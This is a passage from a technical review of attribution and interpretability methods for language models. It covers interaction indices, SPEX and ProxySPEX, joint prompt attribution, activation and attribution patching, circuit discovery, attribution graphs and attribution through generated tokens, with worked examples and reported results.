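The four-run definition depends on the rest of the prompt. Two words may interact strongly in the full text but not after the deletion of a third. Shapley-type scores average over these possibilities. For words i and j, we choose a set R of the other words to keep and compute

f(R with i and j) − f(R with i) − f(R with j) + f(R)

The Banzhaf interaction index gives every set R the same weight, and the Shapley interaction index gives every possible size of R the same total weight. Suppose the output is 1 only if three particular words are all present. Both indices give each pair of these words a score of ½, because the pair has an effect only when R contains the third word. If four words must be present instead, the Shapley index gives each pair ⅓ and the Banzhaf index gives each pair ¼.

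With only two words, there are no other words to average over, so both indices give 1 for AND and −1 for OR. Another variant, the Shapley–Taylor index, also gives scores that add up to the output. When used for pairs, it gives each word 0 and the pair 1 for AND, and each word 1 and the pair −1 for OR. These scores are easier to interpret than the Integrated Hessians values because each word's score is its effect on the output when it appears alone.

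Joint effects are hard to measure because a prompt contains so many combinations of words. A 1,000-word prompt has 499,500 pairs, and a 100-word prompt has about 75 million groups of five. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) say in *SPEX* that existing methods for scoring interactions become impractical at about 20 features.

### Searching for a few strong interactions

SPEX avoids listing the combinations by assuming that only a few matter. It describes the model's output for every possible masked version of a prompt as a sum with one term for each set of words:

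f(S) = Σ_T (−1)^|S∩T| F(T)

Here S is the set of words that remain, and F(T) is the coefficient for the set T. The sign of each term depends on whether S contains an even or odd number of the words in T. This is a Fourier transform for inputs that are either on or off. For AND, the formula is

f = ¼ − ¼(−1)^a − ¼(−1)^b + ¼(−1)^(a+b)

For two words, the pair's coefficient is always a quarter of the interaction defined earlier, so it is ¼ for AND and −¼ for OR.

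A prompt of n words has 2ⁿ coefficients. SPEX looks for the large ones in three steps:

1. It assigns the coefficients at random to 256 groups and chooses masks whose results reveal the sum of each group. It does this with three different groupings. If large coefficients are rare, many groups contain only one.
2. It repeats the runs after switching chosen words on or off in every mask. Each switch reverses the signs of some coefficients, and the pattern of reversals identifies the set of words. An error-correcting code determines the switches, so that the small coefficients in the same group don't hide the pattern.
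3. It subtracts each coefficient it finds from the other groupings, which may expose another one, and repeats the search.

The number of runs SPEX uses grows slowly with the number of features. In the main experiments it was 16,128 for 8 to 11 features, 31,488 for 93 to 215, and 43,008 for 974 to 1,992. For short prompts, running every combination takes less computation. A prompt with 14 phrases has only 16,384 combinations, while SPEX would use 21,504 runs.

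Kang and colleagues used R² to measure how well the recovered formula predicted the model's output for 10,000 random masks. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than always predicting the average. They tested DistilBERT on film reviews and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on two question-answering datasets, DROP and HotpotQA. LIME, which fits a separate effect for each feature, represents methods that leave out interactions.

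| Dataset | Features | SPEX, R² | LIME, R² | Coefficients found by SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 8–15 words | 1.00 | 0.83 | 370 |
| Film reviews | 256–511 words | 0.76 | 0.62 | 100 |
| Film reviews | 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 | 82 |
| DROP | 32–63 words | 0.58 | 0.29 | 77 |
| DROP | 512–1,023 words | 0.55 | 0.46 | 36 |
| HotpotQA | 8–15 sentences | 0.87 | 0.38 | 108 |
| HotpotQA | 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 | 73 |

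Including interactions clearly improved the predictions, most of all on short inputs. A method that lists every pair did nearly as well on the inputs where it could run, and it did slightly better on HotpotQA inputs of 32 to 63 sentences (0.59 against 0.57).

Answering a HotpotQA question requires facts from several sentences, which human annotators have marked. SPEX recovered more of these sentences than two methods that list all interactions of up to three features. In one example with 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction it found was between exactly the three marked sentences. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) points out that the annotations only list the sentences, so they can't confirm how the sentences combine. It also notes that researchers have tested SPEX on only a handful of datasets.

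SPEX needs no access to the model's weights, so Kang and colleagues could apply it to GPT-4o mini. They gave the model an altered trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people, and asked whether it is true that "you should not pull the lever". The model answered "false" 92.1% of the time. Using SPEX, they found a four-way interaction between "pulling", "lever" and both uses of "trolley" that pushed the model towards this wrong answer. They suggest the model may have been reproducing the familiar version of the puzzle.

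For Llama 3.2 3B, SPEX gave negative scores to many words in the final sentence, which mentions physical strain. Deleting that sentence raised accuracy from 11.8% to 20.8%. This result mainly supports the scores for single words, since the deletion didn't test the interactions separately.

### Using smaller interactions to find larger ones

ProxySPEX reduces the number of runs by also assuming that large groups of words interact strongly only when smaller groups within them do too. Butler and colleagues tested this assumption on film reviews and captioned images. For each of the strongest coefficients, they removed one feature from its set and checked whether the smaller set's coefficient was also among the strongest. On average, it was more than 80% of the time.

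The method first runs the model on random masks, then trains gradient boosted decision trees to predict the results. Each tree splits on whether one word is present, then splits each branch on another word, so it builds larger interactions from smaller ones. The method then calculates the trees' Fourier coefficients exactly and keeps the largest. About 200 coefficients matched the accuracy of the full set.

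For a prompt with 100 features, the settings in the paper by Butler and colleagues amount to about 1,300 to 5,300 runs. They report that ProxySPEX matched SPEX with about a tenth of the runs, and that its predictions were about 15% to 25% more accurate than a linear model's. Deleting the features it selected also changed the output over 20% more than deleting those the linear model selected. The reviews and DROP passages had 256 to 512 words, and the HotpotQA inputs had 64 to 128 sentences. The paper's main text lists 8-billion-parameter Llama models for the two question-answering tasks, but its appendix lists the 3-billion-parameter model.

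The two-word classifiers show when the assumption works. AND and OR have non-zero coefficients for each word as well as for the pair, so a search that starts with single words will find them. XOR has none for the single words:

f = ½ − ½(−1)^(a+b)

Butler and colleagues confirmed in simulations that the trees do poorly when strong interactions have no strong smaller parts.

### Searching for the most influential group

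Sometimes an analyst only wants to know which few words together account for an answer. Chang, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *XPROMPT*, introduced a method for this, joint prompt attribution, which they later published as *JoPA* (2025). For the prompt "Write a story about the doctor and his patient", they argue that deleting "doctor" or "patient" alone changes little, because the model can infer one from the other. Their method therefore looks for the k tokens whose removal most reduces the probability of the original response y:

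maximise p(y | x) − p(y | x without the k tokens)

The program computes one gradient of the original response's probability with respect to a mask that has an entry for each token. If the mask multiplies the embeddings, this gives each token's gradient × input score. The program removes the k tokens with the largest absolute scores, then repeatedly tries swapping a removed token with a kept one. It picks candidates at random, favoring those with large gradients, and accepts a swap only if the probability of the original response falls.

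Chang and colleagues tested the method on about 110 prompts from each of three datasets. Each prompt had at least 15 words, and they removed three tokens from it. The table shows the probability of the original response after removal divided by its probability before, where lower is better.

| Model and dataset | Random | One token at a time | Integrated Gradients | Joint search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
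| LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, instructions | 0.842 | 0.602 | 0.726 | 0.549 |
| LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, news | 0.944 | 0.910 | 0.817 | 0.604 |
| LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, counselling | 0.958 | 0.760 | 0.836 | 0.710 |
| Vicuna-7B, instructions | 0.891 | 0.654 | 0.835 | 0.589 |
| Vicuna-7B, news | 0.891 | 0.376 | 0.821 | 0.317 |
| Vicuna-7B, counselling | 0.972 | 0.811 | 0.941 | 0.783 |

The joint search has an advantage in this test because it optimises the probability that the test measures. Comparing the newly generated texts is fairer. For LLaMA-2's counselling responses, similarity in meaning to the original was 0.602 after removing the words found by the joint search and 0.663 after removing those chosen by single-token scores. For Vicuna, the figures were much closer, at 0.620 and 0.627.

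The search took about 15 seconds per prompt, while the single-token method took 20 to 30 minutes. Much of this gap probably comes from the implementation, since scoring a fixed response after each deletion needs only one run per token. Gradients did help the search, which was less successful when Chang and colleagues chose the starting tokens or the swaps at random instead.

The method can still miss the kind of redundancy that motivated it. If two sentences state the same fact and either is enough to preserve the answer, the gradients may be near zero for both, so the search starts elsewhere. Removing one copy doesn't lower the answer's probability, so the search rejects the swap and never tries removing both. It works better when each copy has at least a small effect alone. A successful search also doesn't show that the chosen words interact, since they may be the three words with the largest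 separate effects. Running the model on all eight combinations of the three words would show whether they interact.

### How few interactions are there?

The experiments with SPEX and ProxySPEX are good evidence that a small number of interactions can explain much of a model's output on a long prompt, even though the number of possible interactions doubles with every added word. A 1,000-word review has about 10³⁰¹ possible coefficients, but around 80 of them explained 71% of the variation in DistilBERT's output.

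The SPEX results are weaker evidence that the remaining interactions are negligible. As reviews became longer, SPEX found fewer coefficients and predicted less accurately, so it may have missed some. Its settings were also designed for groups of up to about five words. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the method can fail when the strong interactions aren't sparse.

The number of interactions also depends on how we write the function. An output that needs five words to be present can be written as a single product, abcde, where each letter is 1 if its word is present and 0 if not. The same function has 32 Fourier coefficients of equal size.

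The choice of masks matters more for explaining a particular answer. A random mask hides about half the words, so for a 1,000-word review, nearly every test text is missing 450 to 550 words. An interaction that is strong in these fragments may be weak in the full review, or vice versa. Neither paper compares its method with gradients or Integrated Hessians, so we can't tell which method best predicts the effect of removing two words from an otherwise intact prompt.

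An analyst can measure the interactions between pairs of phrases directly by deleting phrases singly and in pairs. A prompt with 50 phrases has 1,225 pairs, so measuring every pairwise interaction takes 1,276 runs: one with the full prompt, 50 with one phrase deleted and 1,225 with two deleted. These runs would still miss the effect of a fact stated three times, because deleting any two statements leaves the third. To detect it, the analyst has to group passages that say the same thing and delete each group together.

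## The computation between prompt and output

An analyst who runs a model on every possible combination of deleted phrases still learns only which output goes with which prompt. Two models can agree on all of them and compute the answer in different ways. Take the AND classifier, which outputs 1 only if a review contains both "not" and "bad". One network might multiply its two inputs, while another first calculates their sum and difference:

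f = ab

f = (s² − d²)/4, where s = a + b and d = a − b

The two formulas are equal for all values of a and b, including fractions, so they have the same gradients, Integrated Gradients scores, Shapley values and removal effects. To tell the networks apart, we have to examine or change the values inside them.

### Swapping one internal value

Activation patching replaces an internal value with its value from another run and measures the change in the output. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, define the effect of a component n as

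I(n) = L(x, with n set to n(x′)) − L(x)

Here x is the prompt to explain, x′ is a second prompt, n(x′) is the component's value in the run on x′, and L is the chosen output number. A component can be a layer, a single neuron or an attention head (one of several units in a layer that each calculate separate attention weights). In one of their examples, x asks which country the city of Barcelona is in, and x′ names Beijing instead. If inserting a neuron's Beijing value into the Barcelona run makes "Spain" less likely, the neuron helps carry information about the city.

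In the second AND network, let x contain both words and x′ contain only "not". From x to x′, s falls from 2 to 1 and d rises from 0 to 1. Replacing only s in the run on x with its value from x′ gives (1 − 0)/4 = 0.25, so its effect is −0.75. Replacing only d gives (4 − 1)/4 = 0.75, so its effect is −0.25. No real review produces either output. The first network has no sum or difference to replace, so this experiment can distinguish the two networks.

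The second prompt is a baseline, so a component with the same value in both runs, such as one that detects a request for a country, scores zero.

Researchers can also patch in the other direction, by running the model on x′ and inserting a value from x. This tests whether the value is sufficient to restore the output, while the original version tests whether it is necessary. Suppose two heads both carry the name of the city, and the model needs only one of them to answer "Spain". Replacing one head's output in the Barcelona run doesn't change the answer, but inserting either head's Barcelona output into the Beijing run makes the model answer "Spain".

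### Estimating all the swaps at once

Each swap requires a separate run of the model. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron values for a 1,024-token prompt in DeepMind's language model Chinchilla 70B. Attribution patching instead uses gradients to estimate the effects of the swaps.

Let h be a component's value in the run on x, let δ be the difference n(x′) − h, and let M(h) be the output number with everything else about the prompt fixed. The first-order estimate that we used earlier for replacing a token's embedding also applies to values inside the network:

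I(n) = M(h + δ) − M(h) ≈ δ · ∇M(h)

One forward pass on each prompt gives δ for every component, and one backward pass on x gives every gradient. Three passes therefore produce all 2.7 billion estimates.

For the second AND network, the gradient is s/2 = 1 for s and −d/2 = 0 for d.

| Internal value | In x | In x′ | Real effect | First-order estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s | 2 | 1 | −0.75 | −1 |
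| d | 0 | 1 | −0.25 | 0 |

The estimate is too large for s and misses d's effect completely, because the output is locally flat in d. The two estimates still add up to the correct total of −1, since the output is linear in b. As with the token scores, the total can be correct even when the individual shares are wrong.

Kramár and colleagues recommend ranking the components by their estimates, then measuring the real effect of those at the top. This catches components whose effects were overestimated, but underestimated ones may never be checked.

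They used Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters to compare attribution patching with alternatives such as patching random groups of components. Attribution patching needed the least computation to find the components with the largest real effects. It was only somewhat less effective when the two prompts were unrelated passages of text instead of carefully matched pairs.

### Two ways to miss an important component

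Saturated attention causes the first kind of miss. In an attention head, each position has a query vector and a key vector. The dot product of one position's query with another's key is a score, and a softmax turns the scores into attention weights. If only one key changes, the weight for its position is a sigmoid of its score, measured relative to the other scores.

Suppose this relative score is 8 in x and 0 in x′, so the weight falls from 0.9997 to 0.5. If the output is twice the weight, the output falls by about 1. But the sigmoid is almost flat at 8, so the gradient predicts a fall of only 0.005.

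Kramár and colleagues' improved method, AtP*, recalculates the attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only from there to the output. In this example, the estimate becomes (0.5 − 0.9997) × 2, or about −1. Doing this for every query and key takes less computation than two forward passes. The method still approximates the rest of the network with a straight line.

The other kind of miss occurs when a component's direct effect on the output and its indirect effect through later layers nearly cancel. Suppose the direct effect is 10 and the indirect effect is −9, for a total of 1. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, a tenth of the true total.

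AtP* disrupts the cancellation by repeating the backward pass once for each of the L layers, blocking a different layer each time. It then combines the estimates:

score = (|I₁| + … + |I_L|)/(L − 1)

Suppose the component is in layer 1 of a four-layer model and its indirect effect passes through layer 2. Blocking layer 1 gives 0, blocking layer 2 leaves the direct effect of 10, and blocking layer 3 or layer 4 gives 0.1. The score is (0 + 10 + 0.1 + 0.1)/3 = 3.4. This is larger than the real effect of 1, but the component now ranks high enough for the analyst to check it.

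The evidence for this explanation is partial. Kramár and colleagues examined three neurons in Pythia 12B, the ones missed most badly among those that the change recovered. For two of them, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect, as we would expect if other effects had cancelled most of it. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect effects.

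AtP* can still miss components, so Kramár and colleagues also patch random groups of the low-ranked ones to put a statistical limit on how large the missed effects could be. They tested whether the estimates rank components correctly, but not whether the estimated sizes are accurate, so an analyst who needs the size of an effect should measure it by patching.

### Errors from the rest of the network

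Correcting for the non-linear step next to a component may not be enough. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the estimate's error to the network after the component. In three model families, the curvature of the final output was 2 to 66 times that of the component's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated (0.04). Correcting the estimate with the local curvature produced errors of more than 750%, worse than leaving it uncorrected.

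They instead add the second-order term for the whole network:

I(n) ≈ δ · ∇M(h) + ½δᵀHδ

Here H is the Hessian of M at h. To get Hδ without computing all of H, the program calculates the gradient, takes its dot product with δ and differentiates the result, which requires one extra backward pass. In the AND example, the correction adds 0.25 to the estimate for s and −0.25 to the estimate for d. This makes both estimates exact because the formula has no terms above second order.

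Zhang and Wang also use the correction to check whether the first-order estimate is reliable. They divide the size of the correction by the size of the estimate, and treat a ratio near or above 1 as a warning. For the saturated sigmoid discussed earlier, the ratio is about 5 when its input moves from 10 to 0. The warning is correct in this case, but adding a single correction barely improves the estimate.

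For large changes like this, a multi-step version of the method divides the move into several steps and applies the correction at each one. With five steps, the estimate for the sigmoid becomes about −0.45, close to the real change of −0.5. In Llama-3.1-8B, a five-step version reduced the error by up to 82%. The multi-step version still estimates the effect of replacing one component at a time, so it leaves out interactions between components.

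### From components to circuits

A list of important components doesn't show how they work together. Researchers therefore represent a model as a graph. Its nodes are usually attention heads and MLPs, which process each position separately, and each edge carries one node's output to a later node. A circuit is a small part of this graph that can reproduce the model's behaviour on a task. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of the wider family of methods, describes path patching, which changes the values along one path and leaves the rest of the network untouched.

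Edge attribution patching, which *Unboxing the Black Box* describes as an automated way to find circuits, scores each edge with a gradient. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, report that it recovered known circuits better on average than earlier automated methods. For an edge from node u to node v, the score is

(z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · ∇ᵥL

where zᵤ and z′ᵤ are the outputs of u for the two prompts, and ∇ᵥL is the gradient with respect to the input of v. Even GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, so testing each one separately takes a lot of computation.

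*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) applies Integrated Gradients to the edges to address the zero gradients that occur when the output is flat at x. The method averages ∇ᵥL over five blends of the two prompts' embeddings. The blends also allow the KL divergence to be used as the output, even though its gradient is zero at the unchanged prompt.

To test a circuit, they keep its edges and give all the others their values from the second prompt. If the full model's performance is b on the original prompts and b′ on the altered ones, a circuit with performance m scores

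(m − b′)/(b − b′)

A score of 1 means the circuit fully preserves the model's performance. Hanna and colleagues call this faithfulness, a narrower use of the word than ours because it only concerns whether the circuit reproduces the behaviour.

They compared circuits of different sizes in GPT-2 small on six tasks. For naming a country from its capital, averaging raised the score by at least 0.2 at every size. For subject–verb agreement, plain gradients found no working circuit with fewer than 1,000 edges. The circuits of 100 and 200 edges disappeared once the program removed the parts that weren't connected to both the input and the output.

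Even with averaging, gradient methods did not always do as well as activation patching. In one task, the model reads a sentence in which John hands something to another person and has to name Mary as the recipient. With the difference between the two names' logits as the output, both gradient methods levelled off at about 0.6, while circuits based on activation patching passed 0.8.

Averaging didn't consistently estimate each edge's effect more accurately either, and its ranking of all the edges was further from the one based on activation patching. But it agreed better with activation patching on roughly the top 50 edges, which probably matters more for building a small circuit.

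A high score also doesn't mean the circuit is complete. Hanna and colleagues warn that a method might get a high score by leaving out components that work against the correct answer. A circuit's size also depends on how much of the output it has to reproduce. In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) found that a small subgraph, mostly from the early layers, can reconstruct the most probable part of a model's next-token distribution.

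### Large gradients and redundant heads

In *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, Ye (2026) tested whether the size of a gradient identifies the components that a model needs. These gradients measure how strongly the loss would respond to a small change in a component's weights, not in the prompt, so the results don't directly test heat maps or attribution patching.

Ye trained small transformers with four layers and four heads per layer to reverse or sort lists of three to seven numbers, then tested them on lists of eight to eleven. To measure a component's importance, Ye replaced its output with its average value and recorded the fall in accuracy. The rank correlation between gradient size and this fall in accuracy averaged 0.72 for reversal and 0.27 for sorting. Across the ten sorting networks, the correlation ranged from −0.18 to 0.64.

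Some heads, which Ye calls Gradient Bloats, had large gradients but little effect when removed individually. In the sorting networks, removing one of them lowered accuracy by an average of 3.1 percentage points, while removing them together lowered it by 43.8. Ye describes the combined drop as 14 times what one would predict from the individual results.

That figure is the joint drop divided by the mean of the single drops. If the heads had independent effects, we would expect the joint drop to equal the sum of the single drops. Ye doesn't state how many heads each joint test removed, but the paper's counts amount to about 3.5 Gradient Bloats per network. If Ye removed all of them, the single drops would add up to about 11 points, and the joint drop would be about four times that sum. This is still good evidence of redundancy on average, although the networks varied widely. One lost 14 points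 in the joint test and an average of 9 in the single tests. Another lost all 73 points of its accuracy in the joint test but an average of zero in the single tests.

Ye concludes that gradients overstate the importance of these heads. But the joint test shows that the heads matter as a group, so removing them one at a time may have understated their importance. The correlation of 0.27 therefore partly reflects a weakness in using single removals as the standard of comparison. Gradients were also generally larger in the early layers, which may be a separate reason these heads ranked highly.

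Gradients fail more clearly as a measure of importance for heads with small gradients. In the reversal networks, removing the two heads or MLPs whose gradients most understated their importance lowered accuracy by an average of 36.4 points. Deleting components because their gradients are small could therefore badly damage such a network.

### Attribution graphs

Even when we know which neurons matter, we may not know what they represent, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. In *Circuit Tracing*, a 2025 paper from the AI company Anthropic, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues replace the neurons with features that are easier to interpret. They train a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the outputs of a model's MLPs using a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. For example, one feature might respond to the word "digital",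 and another might make the model more likely to output a particular word.

Substituting these features for the MLPs gives a replacement model. For an 18-layer language model, the largest version had 10 million features and predicted the same most likely token as the original on half of the test prompts. To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add error terms that make up the difference in each layer. They also hold the attention weights and normalisation divisors at their values from the original run. The two models' outputs for that prompt then match exactly. They warn that the models could still use different mechanisms, as we saw with the two AND networks.

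As in the relevance methods described earlier, holding these quantities fixed makes the calculation linear, here between one feature and the next. The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t is

A = aₛwₛₜ

where aₛ is the activation of the source, and wₛₜ is the derivative of the target's input with respect to that activation. This is gradient × input between two features, and it is exact because the slope is constant. If three sources have activations of 2, 1 and 0.5 and slopes of 1.5, −1 and 2, they add 3, −1 and 1 to the target's input, for a total of 3. The detached Jacobian uses the same idea to connect tokens directly to the output, while an attribution graph also shows the steps in between.

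The graph for "calc: 36+59=" in Claude 3.5 Haiku shows two routes to the answer. One estimates the sum, and the other combines the 6 and the 9 to find that the last digit is 5. Their results are then combined to give 95. A heat map could mark all four digits as important, but it would look the same for a model that had memorised the answer.

An attribution graph describes the replacement model, so what it implies about the original model needs testing. Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of groups of features in the original model and compared the results with the graph. Suppressing the features for a final 6 disrupted the last-digit route but left the other route mostly intact, and the model answered 98. This is evidence that the two routes are separate. Suppressing the features for the 9 gave 91. If the model had been adding the remaining digit to itself, which would explain the 98,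 we would expect 92 here, because 6 + 6 ends in 2.

In a broader test, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first feature. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes in both models, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but they differed more in later layers.

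The case studies are a less demanding test. The researchers usually changed several features at once and chose the range of layers that produced the largest effect. They also held the attention weights fixed during the interventions, as the graph does, so the tests could not reveal effects that the graph missed because its attention weights were fixed.

The graphs can also omit other parts of the computation. When a prompt used scrambled spelling to disguise a request for malicious software, the error terms accounted for almost everything on the scrambled words, and the graph couldn't show why the model refused. The graphs also leave out inactive features by default, which is a problem when the model answers because it has suppressed a feature for "can't answer".

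### Why the model attended where it did

Given the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The original graph has a strong edge from the first "Sally" to the output. This edge shows that the model copied the name, but the graph doesn't show why the model attended to that word, because the attention weights were fixed in advance.

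Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extend the graphs to explain the match scores behind the weights. If the vector at the query position is a sum of features uᵢ, and the vector at the key position is a sum of features vⱼ, the score is

score = Σᵢ Σⱼ uᵢᵀWvⱼ

where W is a matrix of the head's learned weights. The sum also includes bias and error terms. Each pair of features therefore has its own share of the score, and the analyst can list the largest shares.

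For "Aunt Sally", the important heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles. Kamath and colleagues reduced the features for an aunt's or uncle's name on "Sally", but only where those features affected the match scores of these heads. The model then stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. The researchers had to change 3% to 10% of the model's heads for this. When they prevented the other heads from adjusting their attention, they needed to change fewer than half as many, which suggests that some heads compensate for others.

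The method also showed that when Haiku answered questions such as whether a banana is yellow, some heads attended to "banana" when the colour fitted and others when it clashed. The researchers had expected the model to retrieve the banana's colour and then compare it with the one in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this. Strengthening a feature for red and weakening one for yellow in the match scores changed the answer from "Yes" to "No".

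This still doesn't fully explain the attention weights. The softmax computes each weight from the scores at every position, so a word can lose attention because another word's score has risen. Kamath and colleagues can inspect the scores at all positions, but have no automatic way to find the competing effects that matter. Their version of the graph is also no longer exactly linear through the MLPs, so edges that pass through them may hold only for that prompt.

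Other researchers have worked without a replacement model. *Sparse Attention Decomposition* (2024) traced features that carry information between attention heads in GPT-2, and described redundant paths between those heads. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026), Franco, Tassis and colleagues look for the signals that cause a head to attend to a particular pair of tokens. Their method, ACC++, needs only one forward pass and no patching.

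### Does an explanation need a mechanism?

Running the model without a sentence shows whether deleting it would change the answer, so answering that question doesn't require a circuit. The two AND networks respond identically to every such test, so knowing which one produced the output would not help.

The mechanism matters when someone wants to change the network itself. If an engineer removes d from the second AND network, its output becomes s²/4. The network still gives 1 when both words are present, but it gives 0.25 instead of 0 when only one is. The engineer could not have predicted this from the scores for "not" and "bad", because the first network would have the same scores and has no d to remove.

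Knowing a mechanism can also help an analyst choose new prompts to test. If a model computes the size and the last digit of a sum separately, the analyst might run it on new sums and check for answers in which one is right and the other is wrong.

We still need scores for the prompt even when we know the mechanism. We can know that certain heads copy a name after "Aunt" without knowing whether deleting "visiting" would change the answer.

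Removal tests can also miss mechanisms that the model used to produce its answer. Ameisen and colleagues point out that a mechanism can be worth identifying even if the output doesn't depend on it, because models often use several in parallel. If either of two mechanisms is enough to produce the answer, blocking one leaves the answer unchanged, but an account of how the model reached it would have to include both.

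## Causes outside the prompt: generated text, sampling and training

Much of what determines the last word of a reply isn't in the prompt. For token t of a reply y to a prompt x, the log-probability is

S = log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁; θ)

where θ stands for the model's weights. A gradient with respect to x holds the earlier tokens and the weights fixed. It also takes one reply as given, although the random draws could have produced another. If we let any of these vary, we need more than one backward pass to measure the prompt's effect.

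### Influence through the model's own words

Suppose a prompt asks which river flows through the capital of France. The model first writes "Paris", then "Seine". Let x be 1 if the prompt names France and 0 if it names Italy. Let m be 1 if the model has written "Paris" and 0 if it has written "Rome". With invented numbers, the log-odds are

"Paris" over "Rome": −6 + 12x

"Seine" over "Tiber": −5 + 0.1x + 10m

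| Country in the prompt | Capital in the reply | Log-odds of "Seine" | Probability of "Seine" |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | Paris | 5.1 | 0.994 |
| Italy | Paris (held fixed) | 5.0 | 0.993 |
| Italy | Rome (written anew) | −5.0 | 0.007 |

The gradient × input score for "France" is 0.1, and the score for "Paris" is 10. A heat map of the prompt would leave "France" almost blank. But if the prompt named Italy instead, the model would almost certainly write "Rome" and then "Tiber". The country's direct influence on the log-odds is 0.1, and its mediated influence through the capital is 10.

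The gradient misses the mediated part because the program picks a token between the two steps. If we lower x from 1 to 0.99, the log-odds of "Paris" fall from 6 to 5.88. A program that always picks the most probable token still picks "Paris" and passes the same embedding to the next step. Small changes in x don't change the choice, so its derivative is zero.

If the program draws tokens at random, we can include the mediated part by averaging over the capitals it might write:

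P(Seine | x) = Σₘ p(m | x) p(Seine | x, m)

By the product rule, the derivative with respect to x is

Σₘ p(m | x) ∂p(Seine | x, m)/∂x + Σₘ p(Seine | x, m) ∂p(m | x)/∂x

At x = 1, the first sum is about 0.0006 and the second, which the usual gradient leaves out, is about 0.029. Including the second sum makes the slope about 50 times as large. The slope still greatly understates the effect of changing the country, which lowers the probability of "Paris" by 0.98, because that probability is saturated at x = 1. For a real reply, the sums also run over every text the model could have written in between, so we can only estimate them by sampling.

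Nguyen (2026) describes the "self-attribution fallacy" in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*. Suppose a summary contains an invented fact, and a heat map gives most of the credit for it to the preceding words of the summary. An analyst would be wrong to conclude from this that the source document played no part, because the map only shows which words helped predict the next token, and the document may have led the model to write those earlier words. Nguyen measured Integrated Gradients scores for OLMoE, a small open model, on 120 factual questions. The model's own earlier tokens received 29% of the total and the question received 25%.

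Nguyen recommends stating what an analysis holds fixed and which tokens can receive credit. Giving credit only to prompt tokens avoids the fallacy, but it still misses the influence they have through the generated tokens. In the river example, the score for "France" would still be 0.1. Scoring the log-probability of the whole reply would include the effect of "France" on "Paris", but it would explain the whole reply rather than the word "Seine".

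OLMoE also makes discrete choices within each prediction when it sends each token to only a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. When Nguyen let these choices change along the path of Integrated Gradients, the sum of the scores was far from the total the method requires. Holding the choices fixed reduced the error substantially.

### Summing the paths through a reply

CAGE, short for Context Attribution via Graph Explanations, traces influence through the reply. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, build a graph whose nodes are the tokens or sentences of the prompt and the reply, unlike the graphs of internal features described earlier. The method has three steps:

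1. For each generated token, score everything before it with an existing method, such as Integrated Gradients or removal.
2. Set negative scores to zero and divide the others by their sum, so that the weights of the edges into each generated token add up to 1.
3. For each path from a prompt token to the output, multiply the weights of its edges. Then add up the results for all the paths.

If a matrix A contains the edge weights, A² contains the sums over paths with two edges, A³ those with three, and so on. The total is

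A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix. Edges only run from earlier tokens to later ones, so the series ends after a limited number of terms.

Here is the calculation for the river example, with invented weights:

| | "river" | "capital" | "France" | "Paris" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edges into "Paris" | 0 | 0.30 | 0.70 | – |
| Edges into "Seine" | 0.30 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.69 |
| All paths to "Seine" | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.49 | – |

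"France" gets 0.01 directly and 0.69 × 0.70 = 0.48 through "Paris". A method that ignored the generated tokens would give it only 0.01.

Because the prompt tokens' scores always add up to 1, CAGE can't show that an output depended little on the prompt. The model must have learned that the Seine flows through Paris to produce its output, but CAGE still attributes that output entirely to the prompt. CAGE also sets negative scores to zero, which removes any sign that a word made the output less likely. Walker and Ewetz acknowledge that CAGE is an abstraction and doesn't directly describe the model's computation. They report that allowing negative weights, or weights that don't add up to 1, made the results much worse.

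Experiments compared CAGE with the usual practice of adding up the prompt's direct scores, using five scoring methods, two 8-billion-parameter models and two datasets. MorehopQA contains questions that take several steps to answer, and in Facts, the model lists some of the claims in its prompt. In a deletion test with two measures, CAGE did better in all 40 comparisons, by 11% on average. On mathematics problems, with four models, it again did better in all 40, by 16% on average.

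These comparisons are good evidence that following the paths helps, but they aren't independent because both measures use the same examples. CAGE's results also depend on the scores it starts with. On MorehopQA and Facts, Integrated Gradients with CAGE did worse than a removal method without CAGE on one of the measures for both models, although deletion tests favour removal methods.

Walker and Ewetz also added irrelevant sentences to the mathematics problems and checked how evenly the scores covered the relevant ones. CAGE improved coverage in 17 of 20 comparisons, by 40% on average. Coverage fell slightly in the other three, which all used Integrated Gradients, either alone or multiplied by attention. The largest gain, from 0.196 to 0.458, was for a method that replaces text. The coverage measure assumes that the model relies about equally on every relevant sentence, which may not be true.

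### Moving the reasoning to another prompt

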